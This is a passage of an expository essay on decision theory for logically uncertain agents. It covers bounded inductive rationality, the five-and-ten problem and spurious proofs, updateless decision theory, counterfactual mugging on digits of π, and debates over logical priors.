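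With each choice, the agent gives an estimate eₜ of the reward it will receive. It also considers a collection of *hypotheses*, for example every rule a computer can follow within a given time limit. In each round, each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. An agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions.

**No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's average estimate must not exceed its average reward. More precisely, the average overestimate after T rounds is

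[(e₁ − r₁) + (e₂ − r₂) + … + (e_T − r_T)]/T,

and for any positive margin, however small, this average must eventually stay below the margin.

**Coverage.** The agent *rejects* a hypothesis in any round where the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. If the agent rejects a hypothesis only finitely often, coverage requires nothing more. If it rejects the hypothesis infinitely often, it must keep testing it, where a test is a round in which the agent chooses the option the hypothesis recommends. The hypothesis's *record* is the sum of the reward minus the promise over all its tests so far. This record must fall without limit along the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis.

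The first condition alone is very weak, since an agent could satisfy it by choosing badly and giving equally low estimates. The second prevents this by requiring the agent to take higher promises seriously unless they repeatedly turn out to be false.

### A fixed payment or a digit of π

Oesterheld and colleagues begin with a choice between 0.6 for certain and a bet that pays the value of the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. The only recommendation standard decision theory gives is to calculate the digit, but taking the 0.6 seems rational for someone who can't predict the digit better than chance.

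Their theory gets this result only for a series of such choices. Suppose the bet in round t pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π, and the fixed payment alternates between 0.60 and 0.30. (These payments are invented.) Assume that half the digits are ones and that the agent has no way to predict them. Here are three hypotheses it might consider:

| Hypothesis | Recommends | Promises | Average change in its record per test |
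|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | the payment | the amount of the payment | 0 |
| Cautious | the bet | 0.49 | +0.01 |
| Extravagant | the bet | 1 | −0.50 |

An agent that always takes the payment and correctly estimates 0.60 or 0.30 never overestimates. But in every round with a payment of 0.30, the cautious hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate, so the agent must test it. The hypothesis's record then tends to rise, so the agent has no grounds to keep rejecting it. After some point, the agent's estimate in these rounds must be at least 0.49.

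If the agent raised its estimate to 0.49 and still took the 0.30, it would overestimate by 0.19 in half of all rounds, or by 0.095 on average, which violates the first condition. It therefore has to bet in almost all of these rounds. Hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on push its estimate up towards 0.50.

When the payment is 0.60, the safe hypothesis keeps the agent's estimate at 0.60 or above, and taking the payment is the only option that earns that much on average. The agent therefore learns to take 0.60 but turn down 0.30, for an average reward of 0.55. Always taking the payment would earn 0.45, and always betting would earn 0.50.

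The agent can reject the extravagant hypothesis, but it must never stop testing it. The agent loses little by this if the tests become rarer. If it tests the hypothesis only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, a million rounds contain 1,000 tests. Even if the agent lost 0.10 on each test by giving up a payment of 0.60, its average loss would be only 0.0001 per round.

The example assumes that the digits of π are unpredictable. As far as Oesterheld and colleagues know, nobody has established whether one can guess the nth digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps. The two conditions don't depend on this assumption. If an efficient rule could exploit a pattern in the digits, some hypothesis would use it to promise more than 0.50 in certain rounds and keep its promises, and the agent would have to do at least as well.

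### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent can meet both conditions by constructing one that holds an auction among hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or all its wealth, whichever is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward the agent actually gets.

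Suppose the payment is 0.30, and the safe, cautious and extravagant hypotheses have wealth of 2, 5 and 0.1. They bid 0.30, 0.49 and 0.10. The extravagant hypothesis promises the most, but its remaining wealth limits its bid. The cautious hypothesis wins, so the agent bets and estimates 0.49. If the digit is 1, the wealth of the cautious hypothesis rises to 5.51. If the digit is 0, it falls to 4.51.

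Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance in each round, so that even one with a terrible record can eventually get another test. Each hypothesis's allowances must add up to infinity over time, while the average total allowance per round must shrink to zero. One suitable rule gives the ith hypothesis on the list 1/(n × i²) in round n. The agent's total overestimation never exceeds the sum of all allowances so far, which under this rule is less than 24 after a million rounds.

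This rule can make learning extremely slow. If the tenth hypothesis on the list has earned nothing, it takes about six trillion rounds to accumulate the 0.30 it needs to match the safe hypothesis. Replacing n by its square root in the rule also meets the requirements and cuts the wait to about 250 rounds, but it raises the limit on total overestimation after a million rounds to about 3,300, or 0.0033 per round. The designer has to trade quick tests against accurate estimates, and the two conditions don't determine how much of one to give up for the other.

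The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses. If it could run in the same time, some hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice in each round, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis and never test it.

### Estimates instead of functions

Savage treats "break the egg into the bowl" as a row of the omelette table, with a consequence for each state. In Oesterheld and colleagues' theory, the act is just a label. If the cook chooses it, she gives one estimate of its reward and then learns the reward she gets. She doesn't need a list of states, and the theory doesn't specify what the other acts would have yielded.

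This removes most of the requirements that Savage's proof places on acts. The cook doesn't have to rank acts she could never carry out, because nobody offers them to her. She doesn't have to be logically omniscient, because she compares her estimates only with hypotheses she has the resources to calculate. Act-independence isn't required either, so the reward may depend on her choice in any way, even through someone's prediction of it.

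Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent still does well by several familiar standards. If each round includes an option guaranteed to pay at least an amount the agent can efficiently compute, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of those amounts. An agent that can decline bets therefore can't keep losing money on a series of them. The same guarantee holds for options with random payoffs, if the agent can efficiently compute their expected values, and for payoffs that are fixed but unpredictable to the agent, such as those that depend on remote digits of π.

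However, the theory takes rewards as given, whereas Savage derived utilities from preferences. It also doesn't produce a probability for each event. An estimate applies only to the option the agent chooses. The two conditions don't require estimates for related bets to be consistent with one another, whereas a logical inductor's prices eventually are. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger condition could ensure this consistency.

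The agent also has to learn the reward after each choice. In the π example, the position of the digit is a 31-digit number by round 100, and someone has to calculate the digit at that position to settle the bet. Logical induction has a weaker requirement, since the proof of a sentence can appear long after the reasoner has to assign it a probability.

The most serious loss is guidance on single decisions. Suppose an agent meets both conditions, and we change its choices and estimates in the first million rounds. If the change doesn't affect the later problems and rewards, the agent still meets both conditions, because a finite number of rounds can't change a long-run average or stop a record from falling without limit. The woman with one ticket on the millionth digit of π therefore gets no advice about what to pay for it. Oesterheld and colleagues say that in practice no theory could give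 us the odds at which to bet on an unproved conjecture, so they ask only that the agent learn to choose well in the limit.

An alternative is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *bounded optimality*, a standard that an agent meets by running the best program its machine can run. This standard can apply to a program with limited time, but it moves the difficult decision from the agent to its designer, who must solve the generally hard problem of finding the best program.

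Bounded inductive rationality is also short-sighted by design, since the agent learns to maximise the reward of the present round. Suppose that in each round an agent can work for a reward of 0.5 or study for a reward of 0.4, and that studying adds 0.3 to her reward in the next round. Always studying earns 0.7 per round after the first, while always working earns 0.5. But within any single round, working earns 0.1 more than studying. A hypothesis that recommends work, and promises 0.5 if she worked in the previous round or 0.8 if she studied, is always accurate. To cover it without overestimating, she must learn to work in almost every round, and her average reward falls to 0.5. In Savage's framework, she would compare "always study" and "always work" as complete strategies and choose to study.

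## When the unknown fact is the agent's own choice

The millionth digit of π is the same whatever a bettor does, but some other mathematical facts depend on a choice. Suppose an agent is a computer program with fixed code and a fixed input. Its output is then a mathematical fact that anyone with enough time could calculate. The agent is logically uncertain about this output until it finishes deliberating, even though its deliberation is the calculation that determines the output.

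This can break act-independence. Suppose a program A has to take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and we include its output in the states:

| Act | A outputs 5 | A outputs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the $5 bill | $5 | contradiction |
| Take the $10 bill | contradiction | $10 |

For this agent, taking the $10 bill is the same as A outputting 10, so two of the cells are contradictions and the states are not even logically independent of the acts.

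Even if we leave A's output out of the states because the agent is choosing it, other mathematical facts may depend on it. Wei Dai lists some of them in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Any program that calls A as a subroutine receives A's output. A program written differently may always give the same output as A, or always give the first digit of A's output. The predictor in Newcomb's problem might run such a program. Whether the opaque box is full would then follow mathematically from A's output, even if the predictor decided yesterday whether to fill it.

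*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses the idea that an agent has "logical control" over exact copies of itself, and rapidly diminishing control over programs that resemble it less. The paper leaves open how this would work.

### Probabilities for facts one controls

In the 2014 discussion of Manfred's posts, a critic suggested that representing such uncertainty by probabilities might be a mistake. The absent-minded driver partly controls how likely he is to be at the second intersection. The critic thought an agent has similar control under logical uncertainty, because its deliberation controls some logical facts. If a probability depends on what the agent will do with it, the agent can't settle the probability before using it to choose. The critic guessed that decision theory needed some other concept here, but didn't know what it was.

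Manfred agreed that if an outcome depends on the agent's strategy or programming, she shouldn't base her decision on the outcome's probability given a single action. But she can use its probability given a whole strategy, which is how we found the driver's best plan. Manfred thought the driver also has a probability of being at each intersection. He based this on Cox's theorem, which derives the laws of probability from requirements on degrees of belief rather than on choices. The driver doesn't use that probability in the usual way to decide.

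This works for the driver because the coins at the intersections don't depend on his strategy. It is less clear that it works for a program whose code already determines which strategy it will follow. Only one strategy is logically possible, so the probability of an outcome given any other strategy conditions on a mathematical falsehood. Manfred's reply therefore requires an account of what would have happened if the program had output something else.

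A *logical counterfactual* is a claim about what would happen if a mathematical falsehood were true. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue that two standard formulations of decision theory can't describe an ideal procedure for artificial agents to approximate. They consider logical counterfactuals and the choice of whole strategies promising topics for further research.

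### Five and ten

The choice between the two bills shows how hard it is to get logical counterfactuals right. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent cares only about money and knows both its own code and the code of its world. The world pays $5 if A outputs 5 and $10 if A outputs 10. The agent's code is:

1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if A outputs 5, the payout is x, and if A outputs 10, the payout is y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
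2. If the search finds a proof in which x is greater than y, output 5.
3. Otherwise, output 10.

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, although we would expect the search to find no such proof and the agent to take the $10.

The explanation uses two facts about logic. In formal logic, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false. And according to Löb's theorem, if a suitable set of axioms proves "if L is provable, then L is true", it also proves L. Let L be the claim

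if A outputs 5, the payout is $5, and if A outputs 10, the payout is $0.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that L is provable.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof in which x is greater than y, so it outputs 5.
3. The world pays $5, so the first half of L is true.
4. A does not output 10, so the second half of L is also true, because its "if" clause is false.
5. Therefore, if L is provable, it is true. The axioms can prove this, because steps 2 to 4 use only logic and the two programs' code.
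6. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove L.
7. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

The agent takes the $5, so every sentence that begins "if A outputs 10" is true. This includes a sentence that puts the payout at $10 and one that puts it at $0, even though the second sounds false. Demski and Garrabrant call the agent's proof of the second a "spurious proof". Thinking longer won't help the agent, because the proof is valid and the agent makes its conclusion true by acting on it.

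In Savage's terms, the agent has confused a conditional with the value of a function. The function for taking the $10 bill returns $10, as someone outside the problem can check by replacing A with a program that outputs 10 and running the world's code. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that this requires first dividing the world into the agent and a remainder that can take another program in the agent's place, and that division is most of the task. The agent has to find the function from inside the world, where its own code allows only one output.

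We could make the agent search for proofs about the payouts, shortest first, and take the bill with the higher payout according to the first one it finds. It would take the $10, because the obvious proof is very short. But if we rewrite the world's code to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the obvious proof gets longer while the spurious one stays about the same length.

Making the agent slightly unsure of its own choice doesn't reliably help either. Suppose an agent nearly always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects a disaster if it goes right, because it would be malfunctioning, so it keeps going left. The probabilities are all well defined, but the agent can't use them to tell which path is better.

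A more promising fix is to make the agent take each option occasionally, at times it can't predict. It then learns from experience what the $10 bill is worth. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent would also learn this over a long series of such choices, because taking the $10 bill would yield the promised reward in every test of a hypothesis that recommends it.

An action taken unpredictably can have different results from the same action taken habitually. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its code. A single random theft might benefit the agent, since the interviewer may not be able to foresee it. But if the agent would steal routinely, it won't get the job.

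People have no trouble taking the $10. Someone who knows she will take it might say she would have to be blind to take the $5. This prediction is absurd but harmless, because she still thinks taking the $5 would be worse. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that people are doing something here that we don't yet understand.

### Choosing a whole strategy

Dai's post proposed what others later called *updateless decision theory*. The program evaluates each possible output by its consequences in every program it cares about, and doesn't discard possibilities when its input seems to rule them out. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a short formal statement of an improved version. Let g be a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, and let E be a possible history of everything the program cares about. U(E) is the utility of that history, and M(g, E) is the probability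 that it would occur if the program implemented g. Then

EU(g) = the sum of M(g, E)·U(E) over all histories E.

The program finds the mapping with the highest expected utility and follows it whatever input it receives. The mapping is a strategy, like the commuter's plan for each weather forecast.

Dai's first version chose an output only for the input the program had actually received. This can be a problem when copies of a program need to coordinate. Suppose two copies receive the inputs 1 and 2, and both earn a prize if one answers "left" and the other "right". A copy that considers only its own input has to guess what the other will do. If both copies choose a whole mapping from inputs to outputs in the same way, they can settle on "left for 1, right for 2".

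As with the commuter, the best mapping often gives the same result as updating on evidence. In one of Dai's examples, a program predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls. The mapping with the best average score gives red a probability of 1/2 on the first draw and 4/9 after one red ball, as Bayes' rule would.

Using the function M assumes that the problem of logical counterfactuals has been solved. Dai calls M a "mathematical intuition" and treats it as a placeholder. For the choice between the two bills, M would have to assign a sensible probability to receiving $10 if the program outputs 10, even if the program will actually output 5. Evaluating whole strategies doesn't by itself provide a way to assign that probability.

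When the result in one case depends on what the agent would do in another, choosing a strategy in advance differs from choosing on the spot. Each of the commuter's moves affected only one term in the sum for her expected utility, but in a card game described by Demski and Garrabrant, one move affects both terms. Alice receives a high or a low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then announces his probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob does best by announcing his true estimate, and he is good at working out how Alice reasons.

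If Alice gets a low card, she loses nothing by showing it and 25 cents by hiding it. But if she shows low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she gets a high card. Her expected loss is 25 cents if she always hides her card and 50 cents if she shows low ones. An updateless Alice therefore hides a low card, even though showing it would be better for her once she has seen it.

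### A mugging decided by a digit of π

Demski and Garrabrant say the card game is equivalent to *counterfactual mugging*. Vladimir Nesov introduced that problem in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. Nesov's version uses a coin, but a digit of π can replace it. A reliable predictor chooses a digit that you haven't calculated. If the digit is even, the predictor asks you for $100. If it is odd, you receive $10,000, but only if you would have paid had it been even. You have time to calculate the digit before you decide.

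You now give each possibility a probability of 0.5:

| Strategy | Digit is even | Digit is odd | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | $10,000 | **$4,950** |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

You should plan to pay. In fact, paying is the better strategy as long as you give "odd" a probability above 1/101.

Now suppose you calculate the digit and find that it is even. Paying will cost you $100, and you can prove that you will get nothing in return. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* compares this to someone asking you for money because 2 + 2 = 4, but it also gives an argument for paying. Suppose an AI can't calculate the digit but has to write a program that can, and that program will face the predictor on the AI's behalf. Deciding whether the program will pay amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100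 if it is even. An AI that is willing to bet on digits of π at even odds should write a program that pays.

If the AI itself wouldn't pay when facing the predictor, it would therefore want to replace itself with a program that reasons differently. To avoid this, it seems to need a *logical prior*, a set of probabilities for mathematical claims that it keeps using for decisions even after it has proved or refuted them.

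### What the strategy returns in the refuted case

The paying strategy is supposed to be a function that assigns −$100 to "even" and $10,000 to "odd". If the digit is even, "odd" is an impossible state, and all of the strategy's advantage comes from the $10,000 assigned to it. The rules of the game seem to determine that value, just as the terms of a ticket determined what it would pay if 298 + 587 were 895.

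But the $10,000 depends on what you would have done if the digit had been even, which is impossible if the digit is odd. A commenter on the same post objected that the game is therefore not well defined. Anyone who checks an odd digit finds that it is odd, so it is unclear what she would do after verifying that it was even.

The predictor could run your program with the message "the digit is even" as its input. The run has a definite result, but it shows only what you would do if you were told that the digit is even. If you can check the digit, you may conclude that the message is false, and then you might act differently than you would if you had proved that the digit is even.

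Another method is to alter the program. If your code is "calculate the digit, and pay if it is even", the predictor can replace the result of the calculation with "even" and run the rest. This becomes arbitrary if the program calculates the digit in several ways or checks its own work. The predictor may alter one calculation and miss another, so two programs that behave the same way in every possible situation could receive different payments because their internal workings differ.

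Comments on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggest comparing the lengths of proofs. If the digit is odd, then "if it is even, the agent pays" and "if it is even, the agent doesn't pay" are both true, for the same reason that L was true. The predictor can still choose the one with the shorter proof. Suppose it takes a million steps to prove that the digit is odd, but only ten to prove from the agent's code that it pays if the digit is even. The predictor then treats the agent as one that would have paid.

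One objection is that a digit's value might happen to have a very short proof, and it would be strange to penalise the agent for that. A defender replied that a mathematical fact may work like a coin flip only when it is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. For example, nobody would have agreed in advance to a mugging that depended on whether 1 = 1.

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes an attempt to grade inconsistent theories instead. A theory's grade is the probability that it satisfies a randomly chosen consistency constraint, so a consistent theory gets 1. A mathematical claim's grade is the highest grade of any theory that contains it. The method has problems when the predictor must work out what the agent would do if the digit were different.

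We can avoid the refuted case by changing the timing, as a commenter in another discussion suggested. Suppose nobody can calculate the digit at noon, but everyone can by one o'clock. At noon, the predictor writes down its probability q that you will pay if the digit is even. At one o'clock, it asks you for $100 if the digit is even, and gives you $10,000 with probability q if the digit is odd. If q is close to 1 for people who would pay and close to 0 for those who would refuse, the strategies have nearly the same values as before. The predictor only has to estimate your choice while it is still uncertain about the digit, and never has to simulate you in a case it knows to be impossible.

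So the objection that the game is not well defined applies only to some versions. In the version with the estimate, someone who finds at one o'clock that the digit is even still has to decide whether to pay $100 for the sake of the case where it is odd, which she has ruled out.

### How early to fix the prior

If you choose your strategy after calculating the digit, you will refuse to pay, so the logical prior must come from an earlier stage. For a remote digit of π, a prior from yesterday may be early enough. For the first decimal digit, which most people know is 1, the prior would have to come from before you learned any digits, and for 2 + 2 = 4, from before you could add.

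Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) turns this into a procedure. The agent briefly runs a logical inductor, the algorithm that sets prices on mathematical claims, and uses its prices to choose a strategy. The strategy can then use the prices from a much longer run. If only the longer run can work out the digit, the agent chooses to pay.

The procedure also handles a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can calculate the prediction before choosing. If the agent then takes both boxes because the contents are settled, the predictor can foresee this and leave the opaque box empty. An agent that chooses its strategy during the short run doesn't yet know the prediction, and can see that agents who take only the opaque box tend to find it full.

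A shorter first run lets more mathematical facts serve as coins but makes the prices less sensible. An agent that chose its strategy before it could add 298 and 587 would accept muggings based on that sum, but might also misjudge which strategies make money. Demski, who calls the method "a dirty trick", regards this as a real trade-off and offers no principled way to choose the length of the first run.

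The method also fails in the Troll Bridge problem. The agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll blows it up whenever the agent is exploring, which means taking a random action to learn about its options. According to a proof sketch that Demski had not checked in detail, the agent uses Löb's theorem to conclude that crossing is a bad idea, and then crosses only when it is exploring. This eventually happens no matter how short the first run is, as long as that run keeps getting longer from one problem to the next.

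Garrabrant's *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) gives a reason for the difficulty. In simple models where an agent learns only from observation, it can do all its thinking at the start and write down a move for every observation, which its later selves just look up. An agent that is still learning mathematics can't do this, because its list would have to cover discoveries it can't yet understand. It has to hand control to a later self that knows more, and find a way to make sure that self still serves its original purposes. Savage's ideal of one choice for a whole life assumes that the person choosing already reasons as well as she ever will.

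### Should an agent be updateless about logic?

The best argument for paying is still the one about the second program. It depends on the agent betting on digits of π as it bets on coins. Some commenters on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* accepted that, since a person who doesn't know a digit seems to be in much the same position as one who hasn't seen how a coin landed.

Another commenter thought the difference between an observation and a calculation was important. In updateless theory, an agent usually learns from an observation where she is within a fixed collection of possible worlds, and the other worlds still count. But she can learn from a calculation that a world was never in the collection. The commenter thought she should then value the whole strategy differently, and tentatively concluded that she shouldn't pay.

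Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) argues that being updateless about logic can be dangerous. His main example is the game of Chicken, in which each player wants to be aggressive if the other will give way, and both do very badly if neither gives way. A player who waits to work out what the other will do can end up giving way to someone who has already committed to aggression. Each player therefore has a reason to commit before thinking much about the game. If both commit to aggression because their crude early beliefs make the other seem likely to give way, they get the worst result.

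Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had developed a related decision theory, replied that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn anything and respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the earlier self still has to decide how far later actions should depend on what the agent learns, and may decide badly. Yudkowsky's reply answers the charge that updateless agents must avoid information, but it doesn't help an agent whose earlier self understood Chicken poorly.

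A commenter on Soto's post proposed a compromise in which the agent updates on its own calculations but not on its observations. This agent would pay in Nesov's original coin game but refuse once it had calculated that a digit of π was even. It would lose some money in mathematical muggings, but by its own standards it would never be worse off for thinking clearly. Soto doubted that calculation and observation can be sharply separated, and pointed out that other agents might still gain by committing early. The compromise seems reasonable for an agent that rarely meets such predictors, though the agent would still want to write a second program that pays.

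Demski defends updateless theory while allowing for someone who refuses to pay in the coin game. He treats a decision problem as a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a result, so we can compare how different procedures do on average in the same problem. He wants the beliefs that the problem gives the agent to match what actually happens when that agent is in it. By this standard, agents who pay in the coin game do better than agents who don't.

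But Demski also describes a drawback. Updateless theory gives the best strategy for a given prior, but someone has to supply that prior, including which mathematical truths it contains. He adds that an agent might care only about the actual world, so that it learns something about what it values when it learns how the coin landed. It could then refuse to pay without its earlier and later selves working against each other. Demski says he hasn't worked out the details. If the idea succeeds, it would presumably also apply to a digit of π, and whether to pay would depend partly on what the agent cares about.

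He is also less confident in updateless theory than he once was. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), he argues that the theory lacks the concepts needed for coordination among several agents, and links this to its difficulties with logical uncertainty.

When Demski proposed re-examining the foundations of expected utility, a commenter objected that this would leave the harder problem unsolved. Expected utility theory is about preferences among possible worlds, and the commenter thought we already understand it fairly well. Extending it to agents with limited computing power might give us preferences among worlds that contain the agent, but we would still need to explain how an agent inside a world should think about its own options.

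The choice between the two bills supports this objection. The agent there prefers $10 to $5 and makes no mistake in logic, but it is wrong about which consequence belongs to which option, so axioms that only made its preferences more coherent would not help it. Demski replied that he found the existing arguments for expected utility less solid than people assume. He hoped that better ones would lead to a theory for logically uncertain agents that keep to their plans, without anyone having to decide how long the first run should be.
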